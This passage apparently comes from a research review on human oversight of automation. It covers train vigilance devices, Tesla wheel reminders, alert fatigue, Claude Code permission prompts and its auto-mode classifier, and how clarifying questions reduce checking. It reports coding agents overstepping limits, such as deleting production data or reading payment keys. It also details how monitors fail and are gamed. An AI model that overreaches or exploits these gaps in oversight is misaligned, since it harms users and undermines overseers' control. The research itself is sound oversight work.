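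A designer's remedy should depend on why people stop checking. Breaks would help if attention is fading, and planting faults might help if real ones are rare. If people are neglecting a display for good reasons, telling them to concentrate will either fail or make them worse at something else. Making checking quicker and easier would be more useful.

### Programmers who kept checking

Coding agents are very different from gauges, so the same explanations may not apply. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each of the 36 programmers completed six tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two of them and code with a silent defect in two others. In the remaining two, the code failed the supplied checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

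Programmers readily spotted the visible failures but missed most of the silent defects, and they were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Their confidence averaged 4.12 out of 5 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones in the first half of the session, and 3.94 and 4.22 in the second half.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better. Their ratings averaged 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The ratings were mainly useful for comparing tasks done by the same person, since people who generally rated themselves as more thorough hadn't necessarily checked more than others.

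Many of the programmers who missed these defects seem not to have known what to check. They hadn't stopped checking, since nearly all of them did more than the compulsory check. Rarity can't explain the misses either, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault of some kind. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. One programmer ran the tests, saw them pass and assumed that the code was right. Another pasted in the instructions and asked the agent to handle the edge cases, leaving the agent to identify them.

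Some of the reduced checking was also a choice. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort, which is reasonable in a laboratory.

The interviews that the researchers held beforehand with 12 regular users of AI show the classic form of complacency more clearly. One user described examining a system's work at first and then easing off: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew they weren't checking and called it a problem of discipline. A third had stopped checking until an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it".

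This last remark suggests that a visible failure might restore vigilance, and the experiment allowed a rough test. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference was statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was.

This is weak evidence, because only six people had the intervening task, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same half of the session. If the failure made people careful and the care then wore off, detection should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. One correct result might be unusually reassuring after a failure, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation. Overall, programmers were no better at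 fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

### Devices that ask people to show they are attending

To guard against complacency, a designer might require the operator to respond to the machine every so often. Railways have done this for decades. Drivers on the German Federal Railway used a device called the SIFA, which had a pedal and several buttons around the cab. A driver held one of these down and had to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If he didn't, a lamp lit up, then a horn sounded, and after 35 seconds the train braked automatically.

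In *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (1983), Peter, Fuchs and colleagues asked about 50 train drivers how they used the SIFA safety device. The drivers said they operated it instinctively within a few days, and that after some months it was "second nature". Most released the pedal in a steady rhythm, every 10 to 20 seconds, without waiting for the lamp. Some reported cases where a driver had still worked the device a few times before the horn sounded, despite having closed eyes and a drooping head, or even snoring.

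The researchers then put volunteers in a dark, silent chamber with a SIFA pedal and recorded their brain activity for 160 minutes. In one of the published recordings, a person drifted into light sleep while releasing the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds, and never received a warning. The person's brain activity became more alert shortly before each release, much as it did when the horn went off. So each release showed that the person was briefly awake, but revealed little about the time between releases.

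These were sample recordings, and the volunteers had no train to drive, so the results don't show how often this happens in a real cab. But Peter and colleagues had also tried a simulated SIFA in cars on monotonous roads at night. Even people with no SIFA training kept operating it satisfactorily while their driving deteriorated markedly.

American locomotives have a similar device called an alerter, which stops the train unless the engineer (the driver) acknowledges it. According to a 1999 letter from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the Federal Railroad Administration had told it in 1997 about research into preventing engineers from resetting alerters while dozing. The NTSB found that in a 2014 collision, the crew of one train had fallen asleep and an automatic horn sequencer had kept the alerter from operating, so the engineer didn't have to reset it.

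A train driver can be fully awake and still acknowledge an alert without thinking about it. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) describes an Italian investigation of a driver who missed a stop signal despite a warning that he had to acknowledge. Many experienced drivers there kept a finger on the acknowledgement button to silence alerts as soon as they sounded, and many pressed it without looking at the screen that explained the alert. The Italian researchers blamed the alerts, which were usually uninformative or inaccurate.

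Ozdemir and colleagues' own experiment does not fully fit this account. Nine American engineers each drove a simulated freight route for up to six hours, and the researchers found no evidence of habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated signal, in more than 43 hours of video. They recommend further study on real locomotives, because habituation is hard to observe in a simulator, and they think fatigue from the long sessions may have influenced some engineers' results. The experiment is still decent evidence that engineers don't simply stop hearing alerts. It is much weaker evidence about vigilance, because the researchers measured whether and how fast people responded to sounds, and an engineer who presses the button by reflex would do very well on that measure.

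One way to avoid the problem is to monitor the person directly instead of asking for a response. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has tested driver-state monitoring for fatigue and distraction with locomotive engineers in a simulator.

### Drivers and the steering wheel

Cars that steer themselves in their lane pose the same difficulty for ordinary people, who seldom get more than about an hour of instruction. Drivers must still watch the road. The Tesla Model 3 in Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), *Finding windows of opportunity*, used small forces on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a message to turn the wheel slightly and flashed a blue light on the central screen. If the driver did nothing, the car added beeps. Eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot, Tesla's steering and speed system, for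 the rest of the trip.

Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and MIT lent these cars to 14 people who had never used such a system. They recorded a month of driving, which included 12,161 miles on Autopilot and 3,858 reminders. Drivers responded to 98% of the reminders before they escalated.

| Per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
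|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stayed at the silent first stage | 262 | 331 | up 26% |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 | down 64% |

The video recordings suggest that drivers became less attentive. They had learned how long they could look away before a reminder escalated, so the escalated reminders alone would make them appear more attentive. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Time looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, and so did time spent on phones, food and other distractions. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

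According to the study's abstract, people learned to respond more quickly. First-stage reminders ended about 0.4 seconds sooner by week 4. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about as long to put one back in week 4 (2.81 seconds) as in week 1 (2.77 seconds).

The reminder itself drew drivers' eyes from the road to the screen. They looked at the road for 77% of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, 56% of the time while it was showing, and 74% of the time afterwards. In about half of these cases where the video showed their hands, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder appeared but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to register. In 3% of all reminders, drivers responded by nudging the wheel with another part of the body, such as a knee.

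David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that if a system trains people to think that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that. IIHS and MIT also studied drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, who were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when they drove unassisted. Some were distracted from the start, and others became more distracted over the month.

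Still, escalated reminders became rarer, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline partly reflects a single person learning. Mueller and colleagues conclude that safeguards can shape behaviour, and suggest that earlier reminders and faster escalation might give drivers less opportunity to become distracted. The study had no group of drivers without reminders, so it can't show whether people would have been even less attentive without them. It also examined behaviour only around the reminders, not over whole trips, and didn't test whether drivers noticed hazards.

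### What this predicts for a system that asks questions

Nudging the wheel and releasing the SIFA pedal are always correct responses, and a person can give them without knowing anything about the road or the track. This makes them easy to learn as a routine and weak evidence of vigilance.

A coding agent's permission prompt at least concerns the work. But if the right answer is nearly always "yes", the programmer can give it without reading, and so approve a dangerous command as readily as a harmless one. A clarifying question is harder to answer automatically. If the agent asks whether a discount applies before or after tax, she has to think about tax, but not about whether the agent has mishandled refunds. Any extra attention may therefore go only to the subject of the question. It may also be brief, if the result with visible failures holds up.

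The evidence is better for returning control to the operator now and then. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that experiments had already established that this can prevent complacency, and it reproduces the effect in a computer simulation. Another experiment in the 1992 report suggests that returning control need not disrupt people's work. Participants who took a task back after ten minutes of automation did it about as well as before.

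A checkpoint could work the same way if the programmer has to test the discount code herself, with a refund and an expired coupon, before the agent continues. If she could clear the checkpoint by pressing Enter, it would be more like the SIFA pedal.

None of these experiments varied what a machine asked or how often it asked for a judgement, so this is an extrapolation. An experimenter could test it with fairly little effort by planting one fault in the code the agent asks about and another elsewhere, then comparing the catch rates with those of people whose agent asks nothing. If questions restore vigilance in general, people who are asked should catch more of both faults. If questions only direct attention, they should catch more of the first fault but no more of the second, and perhaps fewer.

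## What happens to scrutiny when an agent often asks permission?

Phones and hospital computers showed people approval prompts long before coding agents did. Most of those prompts were harmless or redundant, so the research on them is a reasonable guide to how frequent permission prompts might affect a programmer.

### Phone permissions and medical reminders

In a field experiment published in 2018, researchers asked 102 American students to download and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the app store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as the power to delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on the four before starting. They didn't know that the researchers ran the store and had drawn the permissions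 at random.

Students were randomly assigned to see either a warning that always looked the same or one whose appearance kept changing. Those who saw the unchanging warning rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among the others, the rejection rate fell only from 87% to 76%. Both groups had the same task and the same reasons to hurry, so the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence of habituation. The smaller fall among students who saw the changing warning could also be habituation, or it could be impatience.

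The students still knew what was risky. Afterwards they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7, and about the harmless ones at 2.0. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the risky apps weren't rare. The students received fewer than five warnings a day, and a coding agent can produce that many in a few minutes.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Their medical software had shown them almost 1.3 million reminders about vaccines, screening tests and the like. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 16% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 27%. After adjustment for other differences, each extra reminder per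 visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting a reminder. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder about the same patient in the same year) was associated with a 10% lower chance.

But the clinicians didn't seem to tire of a reminder simply because it had been around for a while. Only one of six newly introduced reminders had an early peak followed by a decline. It was about flu vaccination, and later in the season many patients had probably had the injection elsewhere. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find a gradual decline in responses among 178 physicians who kept receiving alerts about a clinical trial, but after 36 weeks the physicians were still responding to between 30% and 40% of the alerts.

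Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who differed in many ways, so their results don't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Ignoring a reminder is also often correct, especially the third time it appears. Still, the two bodies of research suggest different remedies, though both problems could easily affect the same programmer. If people respond less because the prompts all look the same, a designer could vary how they look. If people are giving up on prompts because most of them are useless, changing how they look won't help much, and the designer should remove the useless ones.

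### One dangerous command per session

The most direct evidence about coding agents is the planted-error test that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made automatic mode the default in Claude Code. Of the 1,053 testers, only 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command planted among their permission prompts. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

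Anthropic also tested the classifier model that reviews actions in automatic mode on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its performance did not change with session length.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check by the classifier, because such edits are easy to inspect and undo. Most other actions, including shell commands, first go through a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower stage reasons about it before deciding whether to block it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway it with a plausible excuse. After a block, the agent normally looks for another way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude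 Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The number that both blocked and the number that both allowed can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
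| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%. On these figures, a company that already had the classifier would raise the share stopped by about half a percentage point if it also had a person approve every action, which would cause an enormous number of interruptions. A company that had only human review would raise the share by 76 points if it added the classifier.

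The testers were also worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed, where a second reviewer would have mattered most. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of the 116 it let through. If human and machine mistakes had been unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught six. Perhaps some commands had fewer obvious signs of danger, so both the testers and the classifier tended to miss them. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few that were hard to judge could account for the difference.

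### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the result to justify changing the default. It had a vendor record the testers' decisions, but it still had a lot of freedom in deciding what counted as "clearly dangerous", and a classifier built to stop destructive commands will do well on obviously destructive ones. Earlier tests of the classifier give some idea of how much this matters. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked a later version with synthetic examples, the miss rate was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier and 7% afterwards. These error rates are all far too small to close a 75-point gap.

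Those 52 real cases do slightly support the case for human review. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so at least some people, working on their own projects, had stopped things that mattered to them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. The person who made the request is much better placed to know what she meant.

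The testers had no such advantage, because they were working in an environment set up for the study, on code that belonged to nobody they knew, and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably do better than 13.6%, but no one has measured how much better. Anthropic wrote in the earlier post that automatic mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who approves every action carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live ones that customers use.

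The missing false-alarm rate is a harder problem. If the testers refused 3% of safe prompts, d′ would be about 0.8 and c about 1.5, meaning they had some ability to spot danger but were very reluctant to object. If they refused 13.6% of safe prompts, the same rate as for dangerous ones, d′ would be zero, meaning they couldn't tell the two apart.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, a trip to the airport and some spending. In one version, 34 people had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

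These participants blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a response bias (c) of about 0.7. They spent roughly eight seconds on each decision. Many of their errors were harmless, since 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they blocked about two-thirds of the overreaching actions.

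So people who approve every action one by one can catch more than one in seven problems. But Yan's participants had advantages that a programmer approving her sixtieth shell command of the afternoon doesn't have. Almost two in five of the actions were overreaching, each prompt described the action in plain language, and participants had no other work to do. They had also just answered questions about how they felt about an assistant spending money or deleting things.

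### Did the prompts wear people down?

The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, and Anthropic presents it as people doing worse as sessions got longer. But it may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised how many prompts a tester saw before the dangerous one. If it didn't, people who click quickly would be more likely to reach 50 prompts, and people who read each one would be more likely to meet the dangerous command early. The catch rate would then be lower after 50 prompts even if no tester's behaviour had changed. Sessions with many prompts might also have involved different work.

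Even if all of the decline is real, it explains little of the overall result. If all testers had refused the dangerous command at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, preventing about 36 of the 910 misses. The great majority of the failures would have happened even near the start of a session, before the prompts had much time to wear anyone down.

The testers may have become used to approving prompts before the session began. They were professionals, and many had presumably approved thousands in other sessions and other programs. The 2018 experiment found that students' responses to warnings recovered somewhat after a day away, but not enough to prevent the long decline. The testers may also never have read the prompts, or may have read them and not cared. A designer who assumes that fatigue within a session is the problem might limit the agent to 20 prompts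 per session, but on these numbers users would still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

The meaning of the fall to 5% also depends on how often testers refused safe prompts. If they refused 3% of safe prompts throughout, they became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If that rate also fell, to about 0.5%, they could tell the difference as well as before but had become more reluctant to refuse. Anthropic should have the data to work out which happened.

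Cutting the number of prompts doesn't automatically make reviewers stricter either. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and passed ten to the person, including all seven overreaches, so each request was much more likely to be an overreach. Yet the 44 people in this version approved 46% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% for those who decided on all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show whether fewer prompts would help a weary programmer. But it is evidence against the idea that people will notice that requests have become rarer and take each one more seriously. This matters for Claude Code's automatic mode, which returns control to the user when its classifier has been blocking many actions.

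### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (93% in Anthropic's earlier post). That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review the prompts, although they reject proposed plans much more often. It seems more concerning given that people also take steps to avoid the prompts altogether.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting Claude run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Such rules remove prompts that users would nearly always have approved, so the remaining prompts are presumably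 somewhat more questionable, yet users approve 97% of them.

When Yan invited 35 people without a software background to set standing rules before the simulated day, they made the opposite choice, picking "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. People seem to like keeping the decision for themselves but then don't refuse very often.

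Anthropic also had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose the mode themselves, and anyone who followed Anthropic's advice would have kept manual approval for the riskiest work. The safety systems could also have flagged more automatic sessions in which nothing bad had happened, which would shrink the harmful share of flagged automatic sessions without making anyone safer. The comparison does show that manual approval fails to prevent a good deal of harm, but it can't show that manual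 approval causes harm.

Programmers report the same habit. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without looking closely. Of these developers, 64% said they did so "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The rates for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

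Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often waved through some type of action, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be chance, so general carelessness doesn't seem to explain the behavior. Reviewing code is an established professional habit, but people have had little time to develop one for approving actions. An action can also do damage without leaving any trace in the code. A developer who inspects every line of the new discount feature won't learn from it that the agent read the shop's payment keys while building it.

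Developers who knew about the dangers of agents tended to review their actions less closely. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems were also more casual than others about six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, and approving a harmless action at a glance is sensible, but it's harder to justify doing so more often when working on systems that can injure someone.

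Some prompts also give a careful reader very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. One example is a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases that somebody chose to report, so they don't show how common either problem is. They do suggest that some of the 97% reflects people approving actions they had no practical way to judge.

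### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

If users are approving less carefully, they may be supervising in some other way. The main evidence for this is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, that had risen to over 40%. Yet interruptions rose too. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

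Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, and that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

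This is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if supervision had got worse. A beginner who dislikes what the agent is about to do can refuse at the prompt, while a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt, so some of the rise may be interruptions that replace refusals. An agent that doesn't pause for approval may also take more actions in each turn, so interruptions per turn could rise while interruptions per action fell. And Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

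The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who used the tool that much might have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start.

Not every interruption is a sign of vigilance. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons people interrupted, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions depends on how much there is to correct,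 so a rise or fall doesn't prove that people's attention has changed.

Interviews can at least show what people think they are doing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Their findings offer real support for Anthropic's interpretation. In the survey, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and half said they set limits in advance. Many were sensibly selective. About three-quarters checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and almost two-thirds did the same for unexpected requests. Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent was confined to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could do little damage, which is reasonable if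 the sandbox works.

But much of what people described was fatigue. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, until the requests began to look alike: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third interviewee said that with three hours to deliver, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. 40% of respondents let agents run with little active monitoring, so they don't seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the agent work.

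People probably also overestimate how careful they are. Nearly half of the respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but Anthropic's testers refused one in seven dangerous commands. The testers were a different group and had less reason to care, but the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also reported high confidence when they missed a defect.

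Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a settled preference, which seems right. Someone who has pressed "yes" 40 times may trust the agent, or may just be rushing to meet a deadline. If she tells the agent not to ask again because she is in a hurry, it will permanently stop asking, even when she has time to check its requests.

Wu and colleagues come closest to testing whether people who delegate more make up for it elsewhere. Their survey compared how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work with how those developers approved each type of action. More autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and with significantly less in none. Developers who granted more autonomy didn't use more safeguards either. The survey therefore found no sign of compensation, but it covered only one point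 in time, so it can't show how any individual changed.

The developers' reasons for intervening suggest the same conclusion. The most common reason, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

So experienced users probably do supervise, but mostly the direction of the work. Watching and interrupting may well be better for that than approving 60 commands, since a wrong approach develops slowly and is hard to see in any single command. But watching and interrupting is a poor defence against the commands in Anthropic's experiment. A programmer has several minutes to notice that an agent is building the wrong kind of discount code, but almost no time to stop it from deleting the table of orders.

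## Do people check an answer less after answering the assistant's questions?

The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task. Designers add clarifying questions to prevent such misunderstandings, and the assistant's answers usually fit the request better. But answering questions might also change how carefully a person reads what comes next. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with planted errors. People who had answered two short questions spent less time on the assistant's recommendation and accepted more of its mistakes.

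### Choosing a smart lock

The 180 participants, recruited online, imagined making everyday decisions with an assistant's help, such as choosing earbuds for cycling, an apartment in Chicago or a smart lock. Each scenario had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a matter of taste. The lock, for example, had to come with a keypad, be installed within a week, and let in a neighbour looking after the cat on eleven consecutive days. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout.

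Half of the participants got an answer of about 200 words straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, which covered two of the three parts. For example, the assistant asked whether they would rather fit the lock themselves, and deal with the door if it stuck, or pay someone to do it. The answer followed their choice. Where the assistant hadn't asked, the software picked one of the two options at random.

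Each participant worked through three scenarios. One of the three answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, an answer might respect a participant's wish to fit the lock herself, at no cost, but miss her deadline because the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. For participants who got questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. Zheng and colleagues rotated the 18 possible faults so that each appeared equally often in both positions.

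Participants could accept the answer, or mark the paragraphs they wanted changed and write a request. Their instructions were to judge each answer against the requirements, with no mention of errors.

These faults were fairly easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error that contradicted a source, so the researchers dropped factual errors from the main experiment.

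### Faster reading and more acceptance

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reading each answer, compared with 80.7 seconds for people who got no questions. When the answer was correct, they took about 60 seconds to give their verdict, compared with 81 for the others, so the others weren't just spending the extra time dealing with faults.

People who answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of its answers unchanged, compared with 46% in the group without questions. They accepted 52% of faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. On seven-point scales, they were more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 against 4.9), felt that it understood them better (5.4 against 4.9) and felt less need to double-check its plans (5.1 against 5.7).

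Participants' ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, but 81% of those who answered the assistant's questions agreed that the questions made them trust the final answer more. People can trust one answer more without changing their opinion of the assistant that wrote it, and a standard trust questionnaire would not detect this.

The reading times leave out the time people spent on the questions. Someone who has just considered whether to fit a lock herself has already done some of the thinking that other participants still have to do. Her total effort may have fallen by much less than her reading time, or not at all.

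The acceptance of faults is more worrying, and it depended on where the fault was.

| Answers with a planted fault | No questions | Fault in a part the assistant asked about | Fault in the part it didn't ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the fault in a written request | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 37% | 43% |

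The differences between the last two columns are statistically significant in every row except the bottom one. People who were asked questions did worse than the group without questions in the parts the assistant asked about, and about as well in the remaining part. There is no sign that the questions made people more careful in general or drew their attention to faults in the parts the assistant asked about.

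This result counts against the idea that a well-chosen question keeps the overseer alert. If a coding agent asks a programmer about tax, she may be less likely to notice that the same function mishandles refunds than if it hadn't asked. But nobody has run this experiment with code, and the overall difference in naming faults (38% without questions, 30% with them) was not significant.

### Missing faults or letting them through?

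The experimenters knew which answers were faulty, so their results can be used to estimate d′, the ability to tell good answers from bad, and c, the threshold for objecting. The figures below are a rough calculation from the published percentages, which Zheng and colleagues did not make themselves. They count any request for a change as an objection.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
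| Faulty answers objected to (H) | 61% | 48% |
| Correct answers objected to (FA) | 39% | 24% |
| d′ | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| c | 0 | 0.38 |

On these numbers, people who had answered questions objected less to good and bad answers alike, with no sign that they had become worse at telling them apart. The same calculation for single paragraphs gives a similar result, with d′ going from 0.70 to 0.76 and c from 0.53 to 0.79. The rise in c is larger than chance would normally produce. The margin of error on the change in d′ is about 0.5 in either direction, so a moderate loss of ability could have gone undetected.

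A bigger problem is that many objections were about taste. Someone who wanted a professional to fit the lock would reasonably send back an answer that told her to do it herself, even if it met every requirement. Such objections fell from 19% of answers to 11% when the assistant asked questions. Part of the rise in c therefore reflects people liking the answers better, not a greater reluctance to object. People also object less often to correct answers when they like them better, which lowers the false-alarm rate and raises d′. This could hide a real decline in their ability to see faults.

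The published figures weakly suggest that people were less careful in checking the parts the assistant had asked about. In those parts, they kept 72% of the faulty paragraphs and 86% of the sound ones, with the second figure estimated from answers whose fault lay in the other part. That makes d′ about 0.5, compared with 0.7 for people who got no questions. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the pooled result.

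People's own reports suggest that reluctance to object does matter. At the end, the researchers explained both faults to each participant and asked whether they had noticed them. People had kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they said they had noticed the specific problem, and 90% of the time when they said they had only suspected that something was wrong. Hindsight may have inflated these claims, but many people still seem to have had doubts and not acted on them. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the questions made people less likely to have doubts or less likely to act on them.

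### Feeling understood

The researchers' preferred explanation comes from the study of conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" for the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. People need only enough understanding "for current purposes", but they want positive evidence of it rather than just the absence of complaints. That evidence can be a nod, a "yeah", or a reply that makes sense as the next thing to say.

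In one recorded conversation, a person reads out part of a book's identification number, the listener repeats it, the first person confirms it, and the listener says thanks. Both now know that the listener heard the number correctly, but the exchange doesn't show them whether it belongs to the right book.

An assistant's clarifying question can work the same way. The assistant asks who will fit the lock, the participant says she will, and the answer tells her to do it herself. This is good evidence that the assistant received her choice, but it tells her nothing about when the bracket will arrive. Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to minimise the work both sides put into reaching an understanding, so they move on once they have enough evidence of it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people then treat that part of the task as settled, which they call "perceived task resolution".

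Clark and Brennan were writing about understanding between people, so users who go from "it understood me" to "it got this right" are making that inference themselves. It's an easy inference to make, because a locksmith who asks sensible questions about your door probably also knows how long the parts take to arrive. But a language model may well ask equally sensible questions and still overlook the delivery date.

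Several results fit this account. People who answered questions felt better understood, reported fewer requirements to keep track of and saw less need to double-check, but their trust did not detectably increase. The extra faults they accepted were also concentrated in the parts they had discussed. However, other explanations fit much of this evidence too.

### Familiarity, effort and better answers

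Familiarity might explain the faster reading, since people who had already thought about two of the three parts would find the answer easier to take in. It's less clear why familiarity would make them miss more faults, since knowing a subject usually helps people find them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for the option they had picked and skipped the requirements attached to it. That is possible, but it is already close to the grounding explanation.

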